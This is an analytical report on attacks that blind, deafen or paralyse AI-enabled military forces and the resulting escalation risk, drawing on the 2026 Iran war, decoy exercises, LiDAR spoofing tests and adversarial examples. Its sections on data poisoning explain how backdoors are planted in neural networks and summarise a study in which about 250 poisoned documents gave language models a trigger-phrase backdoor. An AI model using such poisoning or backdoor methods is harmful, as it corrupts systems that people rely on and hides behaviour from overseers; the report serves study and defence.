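# Attacks on the sensing, command and computing of AI-enabled forces, and the risk of escalation

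## What AI-enabled forces depend on, and what escalation means

An AI-enabled force is an armed force whose sensing, planning, targeting or weapons rely on machine learning, which is software that learns its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them. Several militaries now field such software, and the United States used it on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. The software finds targets among more images and signals than any staff could review and proposes what to do about them. It needs sensors, links to carry their data, and computers to process it, and an opponent can break, jam or deceive all of these. Militaries have long considered such attacks, but some strategists now worry that a force that relies so heavily on these systems may have a reason to strike before it loses them, and little time to think once it suspects it is losing them. How justified this worry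 is depends a good deal on how these forces work.

### One target, from detection to strike

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to have computers sort through drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, which means it fuses data and proposes assessments, targets or courses of action to commanders. Much of what the public knows about how it works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

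Suppose the target is a missile launcher on the back of a lorry. A satellite or drone camera photographs it, or a receiver picks up its radio signals. An opponent who destroys the satellite or dazzles its camera leaves a gap in the force's picture of the battlefield. A decoy parked in a field is worse, because operators cannot see that it is not a real launcher, whereas they can usually see a gap.

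The image then has to travel by radio, relay satellite or cable to wherever it is processed. If the opponent jams or cuts that link, the image arrives late or never. A delay is about as bad as losing the image when the target is a launcher that can drive off within minutes.

Next, Maven merges the image with other feeds on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. Before Maven, analysts moved findings by hand between separate systems; Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that gathering the data took 97 per cent of their time. Merging the feeds makes it possible to check one source against another. But Maven's users share one live view, so an undetected false entry reaches all of them.

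Bad data can cause failures even without an enemy attack. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and AI's part in the strike remains unclear. It is fairly clear that an outdated record entered the targeting process early and that nobody caught it later.

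Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark the launcher with a yellow box on the operator's screen. Without them, most of the imagery would go unseen. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of that company's pictures. An opponent can corrupt the examples a model learns from, so that it overlooks a class of vehicle, or present it with scenes unlike anything in those examples. A cruder method is to stop the computers, which leaves analysts to review all the imagery by hand.

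An officer now checks the label, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could reach the launcher by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can still catch earlier errors at this step, given enough time and an independent source to check against. In the Iran war, that time seems to have been short. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, or about one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 over 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. Each review could have taken longer than these intervals, since many officers work in parallel and much of the first day's list presumably existed before the war. Still, the pace explains why Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking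 it enough.

The order goes out over links to the unit that will fire. An opponent can stop the strike by cutting those links before the order is sent, but cutting them afterwards may prevent anyone from calling the strike off. The weapon may need satellite navigation, which can be jammed, or may steer by its own camera. After the strike, the force uses the same sensors to assess the damage. If it has lost them, it may believe it hit a target that it missed, or fire again at a target it has already destroyed.

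It is unclear how much Maven contributed to the pace in Iran. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had both declined to comment on the system's performance, and could only assume that it had played a central role. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was crediting Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets, but Stanley runs the office in charge of the system and is not a neutral source. Exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024 provide a better comparison. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US history.

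That saving is also the clearest measure of dependence, because a headquarters that does with 20 people what once took 2,000 cannot find the other 1,980 on the day the software stops working. The dependence is spreading. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to the Pentagon official James Mazol. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines opened it to all their commands in October. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. Units that give up those systems, or forget how to use them, lose a fallback.

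### Data, algorithms and computing power

In 2020 the political scientist Ben Buchanan proposed that AI systems need data, algorithms and computing power, which he called the AI triad. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) uses the triad to sort the ways an opponent might attack military AI. Data is the information from sensors and other sources that is used to train and run a model. An opponent can poison the training set or deceive the sensors. Algorithms are the instructions that process the data. In machine learning they include the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that encode most of its abilities. Stealing the weights shows an opponent how to fool the model, and altering them gives the opponent control of it. Computing power includes chips and the electricity, cooling and cables they need to work.

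A contract dispute can also threaten part of the triad. Anthropic's Claude provided Maven's language functions until a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use in domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliged its contractors to remove the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily bring in another, because fitting a model into classified networks takes a lot of work.

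The location of computing matters as much as the amount. A drone can carry a small processor that compares camera images with stored satellite images to work out its position without satellite navigation, even when its radio is jammed. But size, weight and battery life limit what the processor can run, and the drone has little information beyond what its own sensors collect. A distant data centre can run much larger models and combine feeds from a whole theatre of war, but it is useless to a unit that cannot connect to it. An opponent can therefore deprive a brigade of computing by cutting a cable as well as by striking a data centre. Mazol described two remedies that the Pentagon is pursuing: government-owned data centres, since it cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones, and computing packed into containers near the front. The containers shorten the link that a unit depends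 on, but they also put scarce hardware within easier reach of enemy fire.

Kunertova thinks these attacks resemble those that armed forces already face in cyber and electronic warfare, and do not make military AI vulnerable in a fundamentally new way. The consequences change, however, once commanders rely on the systems to see and decide. The experts consulted for the study ranked people as the most vulnerable element, open to phishing, bias and loss of skill, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power the least vulnerable. This ranking is the judgement of interviewees and one workshop rather than a measurement, but it counts against the idea that one well-placed strike on servers could disable an army.

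### Blinding, deafening and paralysing

Attacks along the chain fall under three labels. Blinding means denying or falsifying what a force's sensors and data show, whether by disabling a satellite or placing a decoy in the field. Deafening means cutting or degrading the links that carry data, orders and positions. Paralysing means stopping or overloading the computing that turns data into assessments and decisions. The labels classify attacks by their target, but an attack on one part of the chain can affect the others. A brigade that loses its link to a data centre has been deafened, but the effect is nearly the same as paralysis because it can no longer use the centre's computing.

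Military writers group most of the sensing, command and computing of AI-enabled forces under the term C4ISR, which stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention* (Dahm, 2024), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, treats these as one connected system whose purpose is to let a commander make better decisions than the enemy. Counter-C4ISR is anything that confuses, disrupts or destroys that system, from camouflage to bombs.

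Attacking an enemy's sensing and command is an old idea. In 1938, in lectures on the war against Japan, Mao urged his side to make the enemy "blind and deaf" and to drive its commanders to distraction by confusing their minds (*Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). His methods were secrecy, feints and a population that kept quiet. The United States faced such deception in the 1960s and 1970s, when it scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply convoys and used computers to process the signals. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) judges the project mildly successful at best, since people on the ground found the sensors easy to spoof.

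American forces put the idea into practice against Iraq in 1991. The air campaign opened at 2:38 a.m. on 17 January with an attack on two Iraqi radars, which cleared a corridor 30 kilometres wide, according to From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*. Eight strike aircraft then attacked the local air-defence command centre. Dahm calls this approach a well-established US playbook, in which US forces render enemies "deaf, dumb, and blind" and then pick off the disconnected units at long range, and argues that Chinese planners, who studied the Gulf War closely, copied it. Chinese military writings quoted by the Pentagon in 2013 describe attacking satellites to "blind and deafen the enemy", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China's growing military might*. Analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency used the same phrase in a later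 report, described by SpaceWatch.Global, and added that navigation and early-warning satellites could be among the targets. Early-warning satellites watch for missile launches, including nuclear ones.

In the old phrase, "dumb" means mute. A headquarters has lost its links whether it cannot speak to its units or cannot hear them, so "deafening" covers both. The same literature usually treats paralysis as the combined result of all the other attacks. Dahm finds Chinese authors insisting that no single measure will paralyse a networked force, only coordinated strikes across it. The use of the word for attacks on computing in particular is newer and narrower. The full triple of blinding, deafening and paralysing has no identifiable author.

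These attacks are already happening, and not only to AI-enabled forces. In the White House's count for the Iran war, more than 2,000 of the 13,000 targets were command-and-control sites and another 1,500 belonged to air defence. So over a quarter of the targets in this AI-assisted bombing campaign were part of an old-fashioned effort to leave the other side unable to see or give orders.

### Escalation and crisis stability

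Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defined escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one side considers significant. It can be vertical, towards more violent means, or horizontal, into new places or domains such as space. HCSS, a Dutch centre for strategic studies, draws the same distinction. Thresholds depend on perception, and two governments at war need not have the same ones. An attacker may see jamming a satellite as a minor technical measure that kills nobody, while the satellite's owner sees it as the start of a much larger war.

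Morgan and colleagues distinguish three ways of crossing a threshold. In deliberate escalation, a government intentionally crosses one. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory, as with the jammed satellite. Accidental escalation results from an act or malfunction that no leader intended, such as a strike on the wrong building. Each type calls for a different remedy. Deterrence may prevent deliberate escalation, but it does not work on a government that is unaware it is near a threshold. That government needs to be told where the threshold lies. Tighter control of one's own forces helps prevent accidental escalation.

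According to writers at the MIT Center for International Studies, truly inadvertent wars are rare, and history has few examples of conflicts breaking out without authorisation from policymakers. This is a good reason to distrust stories in which a glitch starts a world war, but a weaker reason to dismiss unintended escalation in a war that leaders have already chosen to fight. RAND undertook its study because a US Air Force war game in 2004 escalated out of control, surprising both players and controllers. It was one of several such games in those years.

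Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that if each side fears that waiting will leave it more exposed, each has a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war. Stability therefore depends on how large an advantage the first strike gives, and dependence on fragile machines might increase that advantage for both sides at once. China's AI-driven command would also need secure and unbroken streams of data, according to FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts worried about keeping up communications in a high-intensity war.

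Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, combines these points in a 2026 account of a crisis in the western Pacific. Software detects unusual fleet movements and within minutes gives political leaders a list of recommended responses, before anyone is certain what the movements mean. Watson argues that corrupted data or delayed transmission can paralyse decisions as effectively as destroying ships and aircraft. Kunertova is more sceptical and holds that AI by itself neither raises nor lowers the nuclear threshold, because governments respond more to damage and casualties than to which software was involved. Yet Kunertova agrees that speed and opacity make misperception more likely, so the two differ mainly over how much that matters.

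The case for an increased risk of escalation rests on four claims. First, a force that depends on sensors, links and computers is vulnerable to losing them. Second, that vulnerability gives an advantage to the side that strikes first. Third, the machines' speed gives leaders less time to find out what has happened and decide how to respond. Fourth, some of the same satellites and links may also serve nuclear forces, so an attack on a conventional army could affect those forces too.

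## Blinding: attacks on sensors and data

An opponent can blind an AI-enabled force by denial or deception. Denial takes information away, as when a missile destroys a radar, a laser dazzles a camera or a jammer overwhelms a receiver with noise. Operators usually notice straight away, because a screen goes blank or fills with static. Deception leaves the screen looking normal but makes some of what it shows false, so the victim may find out much later or never. The opponent may set out decoys, broadcast fake signals, paint a vehicle with a pattern that misleads recognition software, or corrupt the software's training data.

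Some deception still targets people. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that on the night of 5 January 2025 the first task in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call, because the staff knew that Russian forces were listening. This trick did not depend on AI. But an AI-enabled force uses neural networks, the layered form of machine learning behind most image recognition, for much of its looking and listening. These networks make some mistakes that a person would not.

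### How neural networks go wrong

A network that recognises vehicles takes in an image as a long list of numbers, at least one for each pixel. It multiplies these by its weights, adds up the results, repeats this through many layers, and ends with one score for each class of object it knows. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. The share that goes to class *i* is

p(i) = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)],

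where s_1 to s_n are the scores. Suppose a network knows only launchers, lorries and tractors, and a photograph gets scores of 6, 2 and 1. Softmax gives the launcher 97.6 per cent.

The network's percentages always add up to 100, even if the photograph shows a fairground ride. It has no way to report that an object is unfamiliar, so 97.6 per cent means only that "launcher" scored well ahead of "lorry" and "tractor". An unfamiliar object can even produce higher confidence than a real launcher does. If the ride has a long tilted beam that registers as an exaggerated launch tube, all three scores might double, to 12, 4 and 2, and the launcher's share would rise to 99.96 per cent. Training never corrected this error because the training set had no fairground rides. Engineers can add an "other" class or a separate check for unfamiliar images. These help, but they also rely on examples, and an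 opponent can look for something that the examples left out.

If a denial attack disables a camera completely, ordinary software can detect the missing signal and report the fault before the network runs. Partial jamming or dazzling is harder to handle because the network still receives an image, and it will assign percentages to the possible labels whether that image is washed-out or sharp.

Some attackers craft inputs, called adversarial examples, that exploit the model's arithmetic. In a simplified case, the launcher's score is a single weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and every weight either +0.05 or −0.05. Random changes of 0.01 to each pixel mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.05. If every change instead has the sign that lowers the score, the changes add up to 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. The launcher's score drops from 6 to 1, below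 the lorry's 2, but a person comparing the two images would probably see no difference. Real networks are more complicated, but over small changes they behave enough like a weighted sum for this to work. Researchers had shown such manipulation by 2014, according to a description of SABER, a Pentagon research programme on battlefield AI, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025).

An attacker in the field has to print a pattern or shine a light, because they cannot adjust the pixels inside an enemy's camera. The pattern or light has to keep working as the distance, angle and weather change.

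### Tests on real vehicles

The most detailed public measurements of sensor attacks come from cars. Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker who fires stronger pulses back at the sensor can make it detect objects that do not exist or miss real ones. Until recently, experimenters had done this only in laboratories or against vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less, and from at most 15 metres away.

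*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a 2025 security conference paper by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a roadside device that could aim at an approaching car from 110 metres away. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h, the device erased objects from its lidar data with a success rate of at least 96 per cent until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers give as the braking distance at that speed. They also attacked a car driven by Autoware, a widely used driving program. The car failed to detect an object the size of an SUV, and in a filmed demonstration it crashed hard into a mock parked car.

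The conditions favoured the attackers, who assumed a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height. Some newer LiDARs can check whether a pulse is their own, and the attackers had to know how the sensor scans to get past this check. An opponent would need to learn the sensor's height and scan pattern on a military vehicle, which may not keep to roads. Still, the experiment shows that such attacks are no longer limited to slow targets at close range.

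Printed patterns have a weaker record. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered signs that a driver would hardly notice. Later papers reported high success rates, mostly against academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the published methods on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the cars, using patterns designed on public models because they could not inspect the commercial software. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, though an attack that did work could work every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent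 in the original papers.

Part of the explanation is that once the cars' software detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker therefore has to succeed at every look to hide a sign, but only once to add a fake one. If a car takes ten independent looks, a sticker with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign at each look hides it from all ten only 35 per cent of the time. A fake sign with just a 10 per cent chance of being detected at each look gets into memory 65 per cent of the time.

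Military systems that collect detections on a lasting map may well share this asymmetry. It would be hard to stay hidden from them for long and fairly easy to fill them with false detections, unless someone regularly clears old entries. Patterns designed on public models transfer poorly, which also suggests why an opponent would want to steal a military model's weights, since a pattern designed on the real model is much more likely to work.

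### Why several sensors can share one mistake

The usual defence is to compare several sensors. A laser that produces false LiDAR readings does not affect a camera, so their readings should conflict, which serves as a warning. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the readings. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of such attacks, traces cases in which the software gives most weight to the LiDAR. The false reading then carries through the combined data into the car's planning, and can lead to a collision even though other sensors are working.

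Comparing sensors helps only if their errors are independent, so giving them equal weight is still not enough. Suppose an army faces 100 real launchers and 1,000 decoys, and lists a target only when a camera, a radar and a heat sensor all identify a launcher. The sensors never miss a real launcher, but each mistakes a decoy for one 20 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the decoys, or 8 of the 1,000, pass all three sensors. The list then has 108 entries, of which 93 per cent are real launchers.

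Suppose instead that 100 of the decoys are expensive copies that fool all three sensors every time, and the other 900 are crude ones that fool each sensor about 11 per cent of the time. Each sensor is still fooled by 200 of the 1,000 decoys, so testing the sensors one by one would reveal no change. But about 101 decoys now pass all three. The list grows to 201 entries, only half of them real, while software that assumes the sensors err independently still reports 93 per cent confidence.

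*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) makes the same distinction for cars that share their readings. Hardware limits mean that a laser spoofer can compromise only one LiDAR, so a second car can expose the attack. An object whose shape defeats the detection software may compromise several LiDARs at once.

### The decoys at Zhurihe

Chinese planners want decoys that fool several sensors at once. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses the term counter-AI warfare for operations meant to make an opponent's military AI fail or produce misleading results. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes how troops learn the data part of this doctrine, which includes feeding junk or corrupted examples into an opponent's systems. They also learn to use coatings and emitters that make a vehicle match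 another type in radar, heat and visual appearance, and even in engine vibration. Chinese companies sell full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue force launched a night strike on the Red force's artillery. Plumes rose from the Red batteries, and the strike seemed to have worked. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. The Red commander explained afterwards that the range was full of decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had picked out these decoys, and by firing at them Blue had revealed the positions of its guns to Red.

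Most of Blue's loss, then, came from acting on what it believed it saw. A Blue force with no working sensors would have held its fire and kept its guns hidden. The exercise is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the explanation comes from the winning commander and the account gives neither the number of decoys nor any comparison with a Blue force that relied on human analysts, who might have fallen for the same trap. It shows that an AI-assisted force can lose badly to decoys, but not that AI made the loss more likely.

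The PLA also seems to worry about its own machines. In August 2023 one of its drone regiments added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so crews had to tell them apart. The PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has warned that commanders may come to depend on the technology, and recommended war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice from a computer.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning corrupts a model during training, whereas decoys mislead one already in use. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, compares data poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton before the Normandy landings to mislead the Germans about where to concentrate their defences. In this comparison, the invented army was the poisoned data and German intelligence analysis was the model. Similarly, an opponent who knows that a target-recognition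 system will train on images of its armoured vehicles can influence what those images show.

The simplest poisoning puts wrong labels on training examples, so the network learns wrong answers and gets worse in general, which testing can reveal. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds examples in which a particular mark, such as a painted stripe, always appears with the label "civilian lorry". The network learns to rely on the stripe but otherwise works normally, so it passes tests that contain no stripes. The threats to national security listed in *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) include dormant poisoning that activates at a set time and corruption of shared foundations that spreads to many systems at once.

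In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on how many poisoned documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. However, gibberish is easy to spot, and the experiment did not test whether a subtler fault, such as overlooking one kind of vehicle, needs as few examples.

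It also did not establish that anyone has poisoned a military system. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that adversaries are already poisoning models that defence analysts rely on, and that the Pentagon spends its money on the easier problem of detecting fake images and audio. The article concedes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered poisoning in its own systems. An outsider has few ways to poison a vision model trained only on an army's own satellite images, but many ways to poison a general-purpose language model trained on much of the public internet. Maven's language functions came from a commercial model of the latter kind.

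Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report that more than 60 per cent of US federal employees use AI daily, and argue that adversaries gain more from compromising these systems as agencies bring them into intelligence and military work. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States to use covert action to poison its adversaries' training data, and acknowledges that they could use the same techniques against American surveillance and targeting models. If both sides poisoned each other's training data, each would enter a crisis with reason to doubt its own software and no easy way to check it.

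### Data as a military target

An attacker can corrupt a decision-support system's data without interfering with its training, by altering the maps, registers and databases it draws on each time it runs. The system will use a false entry just as it would a true one. The outdated record behind the strike on the school in Minab shows the harm a wrong entry can cause, even though no enemy had planted it.

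In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the spread of AI analysis of large amounts of data creates an opportunity to use data corruption as a military strategy. They note that Russia, China and Israel, like the United States, are adopting decision-support software for tasks that range from logistics to cyber operations, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. As more forces depend on data, more of them can be harmed by its corruption. Bresnick and Probasco warn that the implications for civilian uses of data could also be profound.

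The war with Iran has shown that civilian data can have military value. According to Sherman (2026), US Central Command received reports that an adversary was using commercial location data to track and target American troops. Sherman thinks the adversary was probably Iran and expects others to do the same. Such data typically comes from advertising systems and data brokers, which record where individual phones have been. A force that knows its enemy buys this data has a motive to fill the market with false positions, which would also reach the companies and city planners who use the data.

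Outright destruction also harms civilians. On 11 March 2026 a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Iranian army and the Revolutionary Guards. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the strike interrupted military pay and, according to the *Jerusalem Post*, disrupted the bank's online services for ordinary customers.

The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives, and lawyers disagree about how far data can count as one. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that some data does, such as a digital log that a weapon depends on. A commercial database is harder to classify. It might become a lawful target if an army used it to find enemy soldiers and their families, but most people who depend on it would still be civilians. Corrupting data raises a further difficulty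 that destroying it does not, because someone who alters a map to protect a barracks may send the next missile to whatever building the map now shows in its place.

### Iran's strikes on radars in the Gulf

The clearest recent case of denial against an AI-enabled force was a series of attacks on radar sites that needed no new technology. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Iran hit the AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a very large fixed radar that gives early warning of ballistic missiles from every direction. Iran said it had used a missile, but Ynet reported assessments that it was probably a drone. Over the following days, Iranian forces and allied militias attacked sites housing the AN/TPY-2, the radar that guides THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

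By 18 March, Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026) had counted at least ten radar sites that Iran or its allies had hit, using satellite images and verified videos (*US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*). A strike on a site does not always mean the loss of a radar, and satellite companies were delaying or withholding images. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* covers many of the same cases.

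| Site | Equipment | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Umm Dahal, Qatar | AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar | Damage to at least one of three faces |
| Muwaffaq Salti, Jordan | AN/TPY-2 | Damage confirmed by a Jordanian source; apparently destroyed |
| Two sites in the United Arab Emirates | AN/TPY-2 | Hits on both sites; extent of damage to the radars unclear |
| Prince Sultan, Saudi Arabia | AN/TPY-2 | A hit on its shelter; the radar may have been elsewhere |
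| Camp Arifjan, Kuwait | Radar domes | Damage confirmed by Kuwait |
| Fifth Fleet headquarters, Bahrain | Domes that early reports took for radar | Probably satellite communications terminals |

Even the best-documented case is still partly uncertain. The Aviationist (2026) reported in April that the first published photographs from the ground showed that the Qatari radar was damaged, but not how badly.

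Iran seems to have chosen these targets deliberately. In an Associated Press analysis, *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026) counted more than 115 damaging strikes on 26 military bases and other sites through August. They found that Iran first hit hangars and the systems that detect incoming attacks, which cleared the way for strikes on warehouses and troop housing. In *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026), the analyst Kelly Grieco sees a deliberate doctrine, "or something close enough to it", in how the strikes moved from radars to communications, refuelling tankers and finally an E-3, an aircraft with its own warning radar. Joe Costa, a former Pentagon official, gives a simpler reason in the same article: equipment on the ground is much easier to hit than aircraft in flight.

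The effect on air defence is less certain than the damage. Tom Karako of CSIS told Beaule and colleagues that losing its radar disables a whole THAAD battery, because the crew no longer knows where to shoot. William Alberque, a former NATO official, thought that the loss of one AN/TPY-2 would leave the wider defence only "partially blinded", since other radars could share their data. The figures that most suggest an effect come from the United Arab Emirates, where about 5 per cent of incoming missiles and drones got through until 9 March, and 25 per cent did on 10 March. But this was a single day, more than a week after the visible damage to the country's two radars, and the government then stopped publishing complete figures. TWZ could not confirm reports that damaged radars had delayed missile warnings. By late March, according to Central Command, Iranian launches had fallen by more than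 90 per cent, which makes any later change in the defence's performance hard to judge.

The strikes did not stop the American bombing. Iran had hit sensors that detect incoming missiles, but Maven drew on many other sources, some of them out of Iran's reach. The episode is therefore good evidence that a weaker opponent can damage a modern force's warning system with cheap weapons, but it offers little evidence that the opponent can cut off the data the force's AI relies on.

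The losses will also last, because an AN/TPY-2 radar takes years to replace. According to TWZ, manufacturers had built only 16 for all customers. TWZ puts the price of one at $250 million to $300 million, while Beaule and colleagues put it at about half a billion. Axios' *Iran war costs grow as key U.S. systems are knocked out* (2026) cites an estimate that the war's first weeks cost $16.2 billion to $23.4 billion, and the high end includes a new radar for Qatar. An army that cannot replace a sensor during a crisis has more reason to fear losing the ones it has left.

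### Alarm and misplaced trust

Denial alarms its victim, often with good reason. A government that has lost a radar usually knows it was attacked, although telling an attack from a fault can take time, and it cannot see what may be coming through the gap in coverage. TWZ adds that having fewer radars leaves fewer ways to check whether an apparent missile is a false alarm, which matters most where the same radar also warns of nuclear attack. The victim is therefore under pressure to act early and on worse information. On the other hand, the destruction of a radar is a definite event whose extent is clear, so a government can protest, threaten or reply in kind. The Gulf strikes do not show which effect is stronger in a crisis, because they were retaliation in a war that had already begun.

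A victim who doesn't notice a deception feels no pressure to retaliate for it, but may act on the false information. At Zhurihe, Blue fired at phantom targets and lost its guns. In a real crisis, a phantom target might appear next to a school, or a false signal might make a neutral ship look like a warship on screen. The victim would then strike deliberately but be mistaken about what it hit, and the other side would see only the result. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in such software can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a human formally remains in control. A US special operations leader said in August 2026 that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict (reported in Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

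Deception can also backfire, because an attacker who corrupts an opponent's data cannot be sure what the opponent will conclude from it. Fake troop movements meant to pin an army down in the wrong place may convince its government that an invasion is about to start. The risk is greater with a poisoned model, since the attacker usually cannot test how the finished system will behave in unforeseen situations.

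An error that the victim notices still helps the attacker, because it makes people distrust the machine. War on the Rocks' *Protecting American Investments in AI* predicts that Russian and Chinese intelligence services will aim at either "model corruption or confidence erosion". In the example with the launchers, officers who learn that half the entries on their list are decoys will hesitate over the real half too. If the same doubt spreads to a warning system, its operators may dismiss a true warning, or may decide that waiting for a reliable one is too dangerous. An attacker may not need convincing false data, since Kunertova notes that a flood of noisy data can thicken the fog of war for commanders.

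Decoys can nevertheless make a crisis safer. If an army has hidden its missile launchers among hundreds of decoys, its leaders have less reason to fear losing them all in a surprise attack, and an opponent has less to gain from attempting one. But this works only if the opponent doubts that it has found the real launchers. If its software labels every decoy a launcher with 97.6 per cent confidence, the opponent may believe that it has found all the real ones.

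## Deafening: attacks on communications and command links

An AI-enabled force's links carry sensor data to headquarters and orders to units, including the order to call off an attack. Navigation satellites also broadcast position and time. Many military radios need the time signal to switch frequencies together.

A headquarters that stops receiving data from its units plans with increasingly outdated information, and units that stop receiving messages from headquarters carry on with their last orders. A drone without position signals drifts off course, and a radio network without a common clock can lose synchronization.

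Live video takes millions of bits per second, while an order to stop fits into a few hundred bits. An attack may therefore cut off the video but leave enough capacity to send the order.

### What each attack takes away

A jammer's effectiveness depends heavily on its position, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. Suppose a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from a jammer of equal power. The jammer's noise reaches the drone 10², or 100, times as strong as the pilot's signal. If the pilot's radio hops among 100 channels, a jammer that cannot follow the hops has to spread its power over all of them, so its noise on each channel is only as strong as the pilot's signal. Satellite navigation is much easier to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 km up. Noise from a jammer of equal power 20 km from the receiver arrives 1,000², or a million, times as strong as a satellite's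 signal.

Spoofing replaces a real signal with a false one. Ukraine's nationwide spoofing system, Pokrova, has sent Russian drones off course into Belarus and Russia. Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026), who visited Kyiv for their study *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo*, report that it also made their taxi appear to be driving in Peru. Russia has responded by fitting some drones with Ukrainian SIM cards, so they can work out their position from mobile phone masts.

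| Attack | What the force loses | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Data, orders or navigation within the jammer's range | Until the jammer stops or the receiver moves away |
| Spoofing | True position or time | Until the false signal stops |
| Cyber attack | Whatever the compromised network carried | Hours to weeks |
| Cable cutting | Capacity, or all contact if there is no second route | Often days to weeks, until a crew repairs the cable |
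| Attack on a satellite | Coverage, relay or navigation | Brief after jamming; permanent if the satellite is destroyed |

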